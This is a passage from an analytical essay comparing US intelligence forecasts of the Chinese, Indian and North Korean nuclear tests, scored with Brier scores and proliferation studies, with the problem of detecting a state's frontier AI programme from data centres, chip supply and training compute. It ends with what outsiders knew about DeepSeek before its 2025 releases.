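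Hoekstra's point about Iraq was a common explanation for the agencies' behaviour. In 2002 they had wrongly concluded that Iraq had large stocks of chemical weapons. A senior nuclear intelligence official told Jehl and Sanger in 2005 that analysts "evaluate the present through the lens of the most recent catastrophe." Jehl and Sanger found that the CIA, then under heavy criticism for overestimating Iraq's arsenal, was among the most cautious agencies on North Korea. The DIA and the Energy Department, which had missed the preparations for India's 1998 tests, were among the first to raise the alarm.

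This probably explains some of the disagreement in 2005, but the split dated back to at least 1993. By then INR had dissented on North Korea's bomb, and the DIA was already certain that North Korea would break any agreement. Neither agency could have been reacting to India's 1998 tests or the 2003 Iraq war. Analysts had also learned opposite lessons from Iraq, since the agencies had underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated its weapons in 2002.

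### Intent and polarised agencies

Froscher thinks agencies develop a "house line" on a subject and read new evidence to fit it. Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, recalled that the President often received opposite estimates on North Korea from the CIA and the State Department's INR on the same day. Froscher regards reading evidence this way as a form of politicisation that analysts impose on themselves, even without pressure from politicians. It was apparently most tempting when evidence was scarce and the reader wanted a firm answer.

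He also argues that the agencies treated North Korea's intentions as a technical question. He uses the distinction between puzzles and mysteries drawn by Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council. A puzzle, such as how much plutonium a reactor can make, has an answer that the right information would reveal. A mystery, such as what a government will decide, has no answer yet, and analysts can only set out what the decision depends on.

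His best example is the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which many people in the late 1980s took as a sign that North Korea wanted a bomb. But the Yongbyon reactor's fuel had a magnesium-alloy casing that corrodes in ordinary storage ponds, so North Korea had to reprocess the fuel whether or not it wanted a bomb. The reactor's design was also ambiguous, because it resembled Calder Hall, a British reactor of the 1950s that produced both electricity and plutonium for weapons.

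Froscher, who managed part of the intelligence work, admits that his colleagues were too cautious in the 1980s. Policymakers found it easy to ignore North Korea as long as analysts kept saying its nuclear program might be peaceful. Foreign archives have since shown that by the mid-1970s the North Koreans were hinting to China that they were interested in nuclear weapons. Froscher still concludes, generously, that the agencies performed admirably in many respects.

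He recommends that analysts spend less time reporting the latest developments and more time working out, with policymakers and academics, how a programme might develop. The 1972 estimate on India included some of this work, but it did not make officials pay attention. This approach might have helped more at Kumchang-ri. A list of ways North Korea could continue in secret would have included centrifuges, which need no reactor, and the DIA might have been less certain that it was looking for a second Yongbyon.

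## Scoring the three forecasts, and studies of many more

American agencies made different mistakes about China, India and North Korea. The table scores what they believed before each test, using the last relevant estimate where it is public and officials' statements where it is not.

| | China 1964 | India 1974 | North Korea 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Wrong: they thought China lacked the material for a test that year. | Right: they thought India could build a device within a year of deciding to. | Right: they credited it with enough plutonium for at least one bomb. |
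| Material route | Wrong: they expected plutonium, and the bomb used uranium. | Right: they knew the CIRUS reactor could supply plutonium. | Right: they expected plutonium, which the bomb almost certainly used. |
| Test site | Right: they identified Lop Nor and judged well when it would be ready. | Wrong: they expected a cave, tunnel or mine, and India used a shaft in open desert. | Right: they saw cable and vehicles at the site two months ahead. |
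| Decision | Right: they hardly doubted that China meant to test. | Hedged: they gave even odds on a test within several years. | Unknown: the estimate is secret, and officials dispute whether it called the threat a bluff. |
| Date | Wrong: they expected no test in 1964, although Rusk warned of one in September. | Wrong: the embassy thought an early test had become less likely. | Hedged: they thought 8 October possible, but only after North Korea had announced a test. |

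Adding up the marks would be misleading because they are not independent. All three mistakes about China follow from the belief that its first bomb had to contain plutonium. The mark for India's test site is debatable, since the agencies had only guessed what type of site India would use, and nobody had searched for the real one. The date is the only question the agencies did not clearly get right for any country.

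### Brier scores for India and China

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. It is the square of the gap between the two, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and correct scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) therefore treats 0.25 as the score of someone who claims to know nothing.

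In August 1972 the agencies gave India even odds, and the investigators of 1974 thought that 60 per cent would have been better. If India had already decided to test or was about to, the scores are:

(0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

(0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

The investigators score better than the agencies, but perhaps not if the odds concerned a decision India had already taken, which is how the National Security Archive reads them. Perkovich conjectures that Indira Gandhi gave her formal approval in September 1972. If so, India had not strictly decided by 3 August, and the investigators' 60 per cent scores 0.36, worse than the agencies' 0.25. The first calculation is fairer because the agencies were forecasting a test within several years.

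For China they gave no number. A reader might take the hedged wording of August 1964 as a 30 or 40 per cent chance of a test that year:

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

(0.4 − 1)² = 0.36

Both scores are worse than a forecaster would get by admitting ignorance. A reader who took the same words to mean 10 per cent would get 0.81, so the result depends as much on the reader's guess as on the analysts' judgement. Vague wording also loses information that forecasters have. Friedman and colleagues including Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts about world politics to common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

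The North Korean forecasts are even harder to score. Nobody outside the country knows whether it had a bomb in November 1993, so there is no outcome against which to score the "better than even" estimate. The CIA's view in April 2005 that a test was unlikely any time soon would score well if read as any low probability, for example 0.04 at 20 per cent.

A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In Friedman's example, a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses may have judged badly or just been unlucky. When an event happens, the highest probability always gets the best score, so anyone who had declared an Indian test certain, even for poor reasons, would have outscored both the agencies and the investigators.

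It takes a surprisingly large number of forecasts to separate skill from luck. Suppose that events of some kind really do happen 60 per cent of the time. A forecaster who says 60 per cent beats one who says 50 per cent by 0.09 when the event happens and loses by 0.11 when it does not, so the average advantage is:

0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

Luck changes the result of each forecast by about ten times the better forecaster's advantage. The better forecaster would need nearly 400 forecasts for that advantage to be twice its margin of error, but only eight countries have openly carried out a first nuclear test.

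### American forecasts about 34 countries, 1957–66

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored 199 judgements about many countries, taken from the general estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons that American agencies wrote between 1957 and 1966. He counted a judgement as correct if the agencies put the odds above 50 per cent and the event happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if they put the odds below 50 per cent and it did not. He left out another 54 judgements because words such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to score.

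Close to 80 per cent of the judgements were correct, but accuracy rose sharply between 1958 and 1960. Miller's *Online Appendix* gives 39 per cent for 1957, 56 per cent for 1958 and 92 per cent for 1960. Only 6 of the 14 events that the agencies treated as certain in the two early estimates happened, compared with 29 of 31 in the later ones.

In Miller's scoring, the agencies did well on two of the countries in the table above, with 13 of 15 judgements correct on China and 15 of 18 on India. There is no real contradiction, because he scored whether they knew that a country was seeking or would seek nuclear weapons, not when it would test them, and the agencies were always good at that with China. His sample also seems to exclude the special estimate of August 1964, which was on China alone.

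Some of the scores must depend on how a scholar defines seeking a weapon. In October 1964, days after China's test, the agencies thought the chances were "better than even" that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years. The National Security Archive (2005), in notes on the declassified estimates, considers this far too early, since India took almost ten years to decide to produce and test a device. A scholar who dated India's programme from its first design work might judge the same forecast correct. When Miller replaced his dates for the start of each programme with another scholar's, the share of correct judgements fell to 75 per cent, but the improvement after 1958 remained.

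The percentages in the appendix also make it possible to work out how many mistakes of each kind the agencies made:

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, and it happened | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted proliferation, and it did not happen (false alarm) | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted no proliferation, and none happened | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted no proliferation, but it happened (miss) | 4 | 13 |
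| Share of all judgements correct | 49% | 87% |
| Share correct where proliferation happened | 78% | 77% |

The last row shows how studying only countries that built a bomb can make the agencies' forecasts look better than they were. In the 1950s, the agencies predicted proliferation in 14 of the 18 cases where it happened, but they also raised 18 false alarms. They would have been right more often if they had predicted no proliferation every time.

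Miller correctly points out that predictions of both proliferation and restraint became more reliable. But the agencies missed about the same share of real cases in the 1960s as in the 1950s. They had learned to stop suspecting countries that did not want the bomb, but these numbers show little sign that they had become better at detecting those that did. With only 18 real cases in the early period, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

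### Countries missing from a history of nuclear tests

The false alarms were mostly about American allies and other friendly countries. In 1957 the agencies gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and thought Sweden would probably build one. They wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries at least twice in the 1950s: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. None of these has tested a nuclear weapon, so a comparison of first tests would leave them out. The suspicion of Sweden had some basis, because its armed forces ran a secret weapons research programme for years before the country gave up the idea.

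One thesis, *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs*, compares the Soviet Union, China and North Korea and finds different failures in each case. Like a post-mortem that starts from a failure, it includes only countries that tested, and none like Sweden, which never did. A comparison of China, India and North Korea has the same weakness. If the agencies had warned of a test at every new tunnel and every absent physicist, they would have done better in all three countries, and the comparison would have missed their false alarms elsewhere.

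A list of tests also leaves out some of the worst misses, which concerned Israel, because Israel has never openly tested. In December 1964 the CIA judged that Israel had "probably decided to not build nuclear weapons", but according to the historian Avner Cohen, Israel had an operational weapon by May 1967. West German intelligence was much slower. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes a 1985 briefing for a West German minister that mentioned press reports of Israeli weapons but said the intelligence service had yet to find proof.

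### Overestimates or underestimates?

Scholars disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount think overestimates are. An early version of their study, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. American agencies overestimated these states' progress much more often than they underestimated it or got it right. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, they overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, Iran and North Korea.

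Alex Bollfrass found nearly the opposite. He spent several years in government archives comparing how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In Good Authority, a political science site, he reports that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while half of the two German services' estimates were wrong. Since the 1960s, the agencies had made ten times as many underestimates as overestimates.

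Bollfrass's figure of 90 per cent is hard to interpret, because his article does not say how many estimates he scored or how close an estimate had to be to count as correct. If most of them concerned countries with no weapons programme, a high score would have been easy to get. His comparison between the services is more informative, if they assessed much the same countries. He also argues that scholars and journalists judge intelligence by famous disasters. The official record encourages this, as the Indian post-mortem illustrates.

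The two studies contradict each other on North Korea. Montgomery counted it as an overestimate, while Bollfrass says that the United States underestimated its ability to build weapons. They probably disagree because they wrote at different times. In the summer of 2010 Montgomery thought that American warnings about North Korean enrichment looked dubious. That November the North Koreans showed Siegfried Hecker a hall full of centrifuges. Bollfrass was writing after North Korea had developed long-range missiles. Scholars can only judge an estimate against what they know at the time, and what they know about a secret programme may change.

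Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of countries. Montgomery's sample includes Libya and Iraq, which had a lot of foreign help and still failed. Analysts who saw their foreign purchases could easily have mistaken them for progress. But if a programme later succeeds, cautious analysts appear to have underestimated it. A sample of failed programmes will therefore tend to contain overestimates, and a sample of successful ones underestimates.

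China, India and North Korea all succeeded, so the best-known mistakes about them are, unsurprisingly, underestimates. But a single label for the forecasts about each country is too crude. In 1960 American forecasters expected China's test too early, and in 1964 they expected it too late. They had several false alarms about India before its 1974 test surprised them, and another about North Korea in 2005.

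Forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb have more consistently been too high. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed such forecasts since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic, with independent experts worse than the intelligence agencies. One likely reason is that many more countries can build a bomb than want one, so forecasters who focus on capability predict too many nuclear states. The investigators of 1974 blamed the same focus for the opposite mistake, failing to predict a test.

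Montgomery and Mount blame the overestimates mainly on policy. Montgomery again cites North Korea, about which American warnings became more alarming in the early 2000s as relations worsened. This is weak evidence that policy caused the change, because the new intelligence on enrichment was one reason relations worsened. Policy can also lead to underestimates. Nixon and Kissinger's lack of interest in proliferation probably helped make India's test a surprise.

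Bollfrass's other findings are easier to square with the three cases:

- Agencies did worse on large and complex programmes, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for it.
- Stricter international inspections went with better estimates, even when inspectors only checked the accounts of declared plants. This fits North Korea, where the Americans knew much less about Yongbyon once the inspectors had left.
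- Agencies did worse on programmes that imported heavily, although imports ought to be easier to trace. British and American intelligence had watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment from early in his career and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.
- Analysts learned a good deal from formal diplomatic commitments, especially from the restrictions that a government refused to accept.

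### Did the agencies learn?

Miller attributes the improvement in 1960 to learning from earlier mistakes. In October 1958 the US Intelligence Board reviewed that summer's estimate, found the sources on French plans inadequate and asked for more reporting from embassies, the armed services and the CIA. The agencies' judgements improved most on the countries identified in 1958 as intelligence targets. Their Brier score on these countries fell from 0.520, far worse than an uninformed guess would score, to 0.065. After adjusting for other differences between the countries, the share of correct judgements rose by about 70 percentage points for the targets and 14 for the rest.

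Miller tests several other explanations for the improvement, and none fits well. President Kennedy cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but he took office after accuracy had improved. The membership of the board that supervised the estimates changed a good deal between 1957 and 1958 but apparently not between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose most. CORONA satellites came into use at about the right time, but they photographed China, India and Israel, while most of the improvement concerned West European countries and Japan. Vaguer language does not explain the improvement either, since the share of judgements too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s.

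There are still two reasons for caution. Forecasts as poor as those that scored 0.520 would probably have improved even without a review. The 199 judgements also come from only seven estimates, which repeatedly cover the same countries. Once the agencies had realised that Japan was not going to build a bomb, they could make the same correct judgement every year or two.

The review of 1958 seems to have worked much better than the Indian post-mortem, which had achieved little by 1976. It also set an easier task. American embassy staff in Stockholm or Tokyo could ask politicians and officials what they thought about nuclear weapons, and some would answer honestly, whereas the few people in New Delhi who knew about the test were hiding it.

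Miller's data also have a gap in the years just before India's test. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the next general estimate after the 1960s came a few months after the test. Miller found 89 per cent of that estimate's judgements correct, so the agencies had not returned to the mistakes of the 1950s, but this does not show how accurate they were in 1973.

The appendix shows that the agencies were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right when they forecast over a period shorter than the usual ten years, allowing for other differences. This is discouraging for governments that need a warning, because a correct forecast that a country will seek a bomb within a decade may not help them prepare for a test next month.

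Newer research suggests that officials' intuitions are part of the problem. Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to judge how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they judged 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they judged 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time, so they were especially prone to believe false statements. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and agencies may do better when they deliberate. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, for example, found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were too cautious.

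Friedman also gave some of the officials two minutes of reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it, but they would still have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

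## Engineering estimates: the physical signs of a frontier AI programme

Like a nuclear weapons programme, a frontier AI programme needs a large, expensive plant that outsiders may be able to see. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total is called its training compute. Researchers can now estimate the size of an AI data centre from satellite pictures, usually to within a factor of about 1.4. Estimating what a developer could achieve there is much harder, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

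### What a programme needs

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the chips need a type of fast memory that is also scarce. Researchers can therefore estimate a country's chip output from its memory supply. Using this method, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has 73 times as much usable memory as China's Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

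Sales figures and customs records can help show where chips go, at least when the trade is legal, but not what buyers do with them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so a country could own many chips without having a frontier programme.

A data centre needs heavy power lines, and it needs cooling equipment because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. It usually also has rows of diesel generators in case the grid fails. Grid operators sometimes report large new loads, and American local governments publish many of the permits that builders need. An air-quality permit, for example, often gives the number and size of the generators. Researchers have much less information in countries where officials do not publish such documents.

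Networking equipment and staff are harder to observe. Chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so developers connect them with fast cables and switches. This equipment is indoors, and outsiders would mostly learn of it from orders. Job advertisements and moves between employers may show that somebody is assembling a team. A researcher who stops publishing is a weak clue, since many people in commercial AI do not publish.

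### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure sites. They usually begin with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, then search satellite pictures of the area. Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above, so the researchers look for cooling units, generators and an electrical substation together. They at first knew only the county for some Amazon sites in Mississippi. They found a large area of freshly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's in Indiana.

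The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans. From the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, they have worked out how much heat a unit of each type and size can remove. This gives a rough figure for the power that the computers use:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Calculating from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts. If the researchers do not know which chips are inside, they infer the type from the owner and the date, then estimate how many chips that much power could run.

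Epoch thinks that 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The error could easily be larger for a secret site, because Epoch tuned and checked its cooling model on the same commercial data centres. Epoch also once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a plausible number might have gone uncorrected for longer, as the misreading of Baotou did.

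Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are difficult to work out from satellite pictures. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists concedes that nobody can see chips through a roof, but argues that pictures can confirm construction and roughly indicate capacity. Epoch's results support the Federation on capacity. The Federation also compared pictures of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with commercial announcements and found inconsistencies, so it recommends satellite pictures as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. It studied mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack a clear signature.

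Many sites are missing from the public record altogether. On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but a site's absence from the database is very weak evidence that it does not exist.

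Researchers can learn a lot about a site once they know where to look, as a Chinese example shows. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders in Inner Mongolia began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025. The researchers could tell it was operating because some of the cooling fans had left coloured smears in pictures of the site, a sign that they were spinning. For later buildings they also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 three buildings were running, and together they used about 170 megawatts and had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit.

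At Horinger, 20 months passed between the first visible work and the first use. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch tracks. A state that builds a new site therefore gives foreign governments at least a year to notice it. If it uses an existing data centre, they may get no such warning.

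### One training run

Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, and that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and network, the computers draw 14 megawatts. Cooling and other losses might bring the total to 20 megawatts.

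These assumptions fit an H100 running at about a fifth of its peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. For one of Nvidia's later Blackwell chips, which is faster, the table below assumes a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, a sustained speed of a fifth of that, and a power draw of 2.1 kilowatts, including the chip's share of other equipment. It counts Horinger as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, although Huawei's chips may be harder to keep fully used. The fourth column shows how long it would take to reach the same capability after a year in which algorithms became six times more efficient.

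| Chips | Operations a second | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time after a sixfold gain | Computer power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 290 days | 48 days | 14 MW |
| 10,000 Blackwell chips | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 116 days | 19 days | 21 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, August 2026 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 36 days | 6 days | 170 MW |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could finish the original run in about two and a half days.

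The run on 10,000 H100s would be unremarkable from outside. It would need about a twelfth of the power that Horinger uses, and about a seventh of that of a single building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment expected infrared sensors to detect reactors of 40 to 50 megawatts, and the run would give off at most half as much heat as those. At Epoch's average cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the whole cluster would cost about $530 million, which many governments could afford.

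The same run would be even harder to notice in a large commercial data centre. Cooling units look the same whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, and Epoch's researchers sometimes do not know who is using a site they have otherwise measured well. Training draws power day and night, while customers' demand rises and falls. A grid operator might notice the difference, but a foreign government would need the operator's meter readings to see it.

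### How fast algorithms improve

The sixfold gain in the table is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. They estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

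e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta and with four models each. Two of these families implied rates of 4 and 20 times a year, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50. After a year, the 290-day run could therefore take anywhere from six to 290 days. This uncertainty is much larger than that in a site's power, which may be off by a factor of 1.4.

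Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. However, their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth as many as the run in the example. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so a small experiment would miss most of their effect.

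*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes an even smaller gain to the core learning algorithm, probably less than tenfold since 2018. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests much faster progress, a factor of 60 a year, in reaching a capability that somebody else has already reached, although a comment on it gives 16 to 26 for some levels. The catch-up rate matters more for a state that wants to copy what others have done. If it is close to that high, an estimate of how many chips such a state needs would be badly out of date within months.

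### Why large clusters are still hard to hide

A programme needs far more computing than its final training run uses, because researchers first have to test their ideas on chips too. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s costs about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that spending. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, which a secret state programme would not have to do, but even a modest share for research would be many times the cost of the run.

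Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how much these experiments matter:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same staff and a tenth of the research compute, a laboratory would progress at about 35 per cent of the speed, so a small cluster would slow it considerably but not stop it. This estimate relies on exponents that one researcher assumed, but the idea behind them is reasonable, because even good researchers have to test their ideas to find out which ones work.

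Staying at the frontier is also harder than reaching a fixed level once. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Without more compute, better algorithms would have added about 0.3 points a year. On those figures, a state that kept up with every new algorithm but never bought another chip would fall about five months further behind each year. The estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the state might fall behind much faster or hardly at all.

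Epoch found that the computing capacity of the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A state that wanted to match the leading companies would have to build sites large enough for satellites to photograph easily, and it would need large numbers of chips from a few suppliers.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a better argument about how many models China can train and how many customers it can serve than about whether it can train one frontier model, because Horinger alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

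### Why counting chips can mislead

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

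One of these outside estimates came from Vladimir Nesov, who replied to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post about the disclosure. Nesov had guessed, partly from Anthropic's prices, that its Opus 4 models needed about 50,000 H100s, and lowered the guess to about 25,000 after the disclosure. This is a large error for a commercial product that anyone can buy and test. An outsider estimating the compute behind a secret model would have neither prices nor test results to work from.

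Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models. Nesov thinks the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. But Nesov also guesses that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient, which would reduce the operations needed for a model of that level to 10²⁶.

The post discussed Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their improvements in algorithms. The planners thought this would be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the improvements. backslashN worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be large enough, or might be already. The worry is justified if the dangerous capabilities need no more compute than Kaplan's figures, but nobody has established how much they need.

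IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. A regulator who can demand a developer's records could easily apply the lower threshold, but a foreign government would find training runs of that size much harder to detect from outside, because 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in 290 days while drawing only 1.4 megawatts.

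The compute spent on pretraining, the first stage of training, is a particularly poor guide to a model's capability. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower. The companies test their models under different conditions, so the comparison between the three Claude models is more reliable.

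Outsiders can also look for signs of faster progress in published test scores. Ho and colleagues tested whether these scores would reveal a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. In simulations they could usually detect it within two or three months, but they also got a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. The method does not work for a state that publishes no scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute between different uses, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators check its own figures. This would provide much of the missing information about companies that agree to it.

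Analysts who judge a state's AI progress from its visible chips are making an assumption like the one behind the August 1964 estimate, which dated China's bomb from the only plutonium reactor the agencies had identified. The assumption about chips is safer in one way, because China could make a bomb from uranium instead of plutonium, but no frontier developer has found a substitute for large numbers of advanced chips. It is weaker in another way. A bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material however skilled its designers are, but nobody knows how little computation a frontier model requires, and the amount needed for any particular capability has been falling. A large cluster is therefore good evidence that a state could train such a model, but analysts who fail to find one have only weak evidence that the state could not.

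## What outsiders knew about AI developers before major releases

No state has left a joint frontier AI laboratory and built its own programme, so there is no direct evidence of how well others would detect such a programme. The closest evidence comes from outsiders' attempts to follow rival AI companies. The best-known surprise came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed investors and American officials, although DeepSeek had already published most of what they needed to know.

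Companies are an imperfect stand-in for a state that has just left a joint laboratory. They want customers and recruits, so they release models, publish papers and advertise jobs. A secret state programme might do none of these, and outsiders would probably know less about it than they knew about DeepSeek. But the laboratory's remaining members would have an obvious reason to watch the state, while few people outside the industry were watching DeepSeek.

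### What DeepSeek had published before January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before any American export restrictions, and set up DeepSeek in May 2023. A year later DeepSeek released its V2 model, which used a technique that cut the memory needed to store a conversation by about 93 per cent.

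On 20 November 2024 DeepSeek put online a preview of R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company's announcement, reproduced in The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*, claimed that the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests and promised an open release. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, suggests how little even interested readers knew. The poster was "not really familiar with the company" and had thought Chinese developers were at least a year behind. In the replies, one reader noticed that DeepSeek gave everyone 50 free messages a day, while OpenAI gave paying subscribers 30 a week, and guessed that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to run its model. Another linked to a June Financial Times article about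 the company.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, described DeepSeek's next model. The company reported that V3, trained on only 2,048 chips, scored about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading American models. It also disclosed that it had used one of its R1 models to help train V3, so attentive readers could tell that the R1 series included more than the preview. V3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were free to download, so anyone with enough hardware could check the scores.

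DeepSeek followed with R1 on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard school mathematics competition, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent against 75.7) and much lower on factual recall (30.1 against 47.0).

Investors reacted late to DeepSeek's V3 model. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent on 27 January, a month after the V3 paper described the model's low-cost training run. S&P Global calls the response "delayed" and says investors became more aware of V3's efficiency after R1 came out and Americans took up the DeepSeek app.

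### How much the models cost

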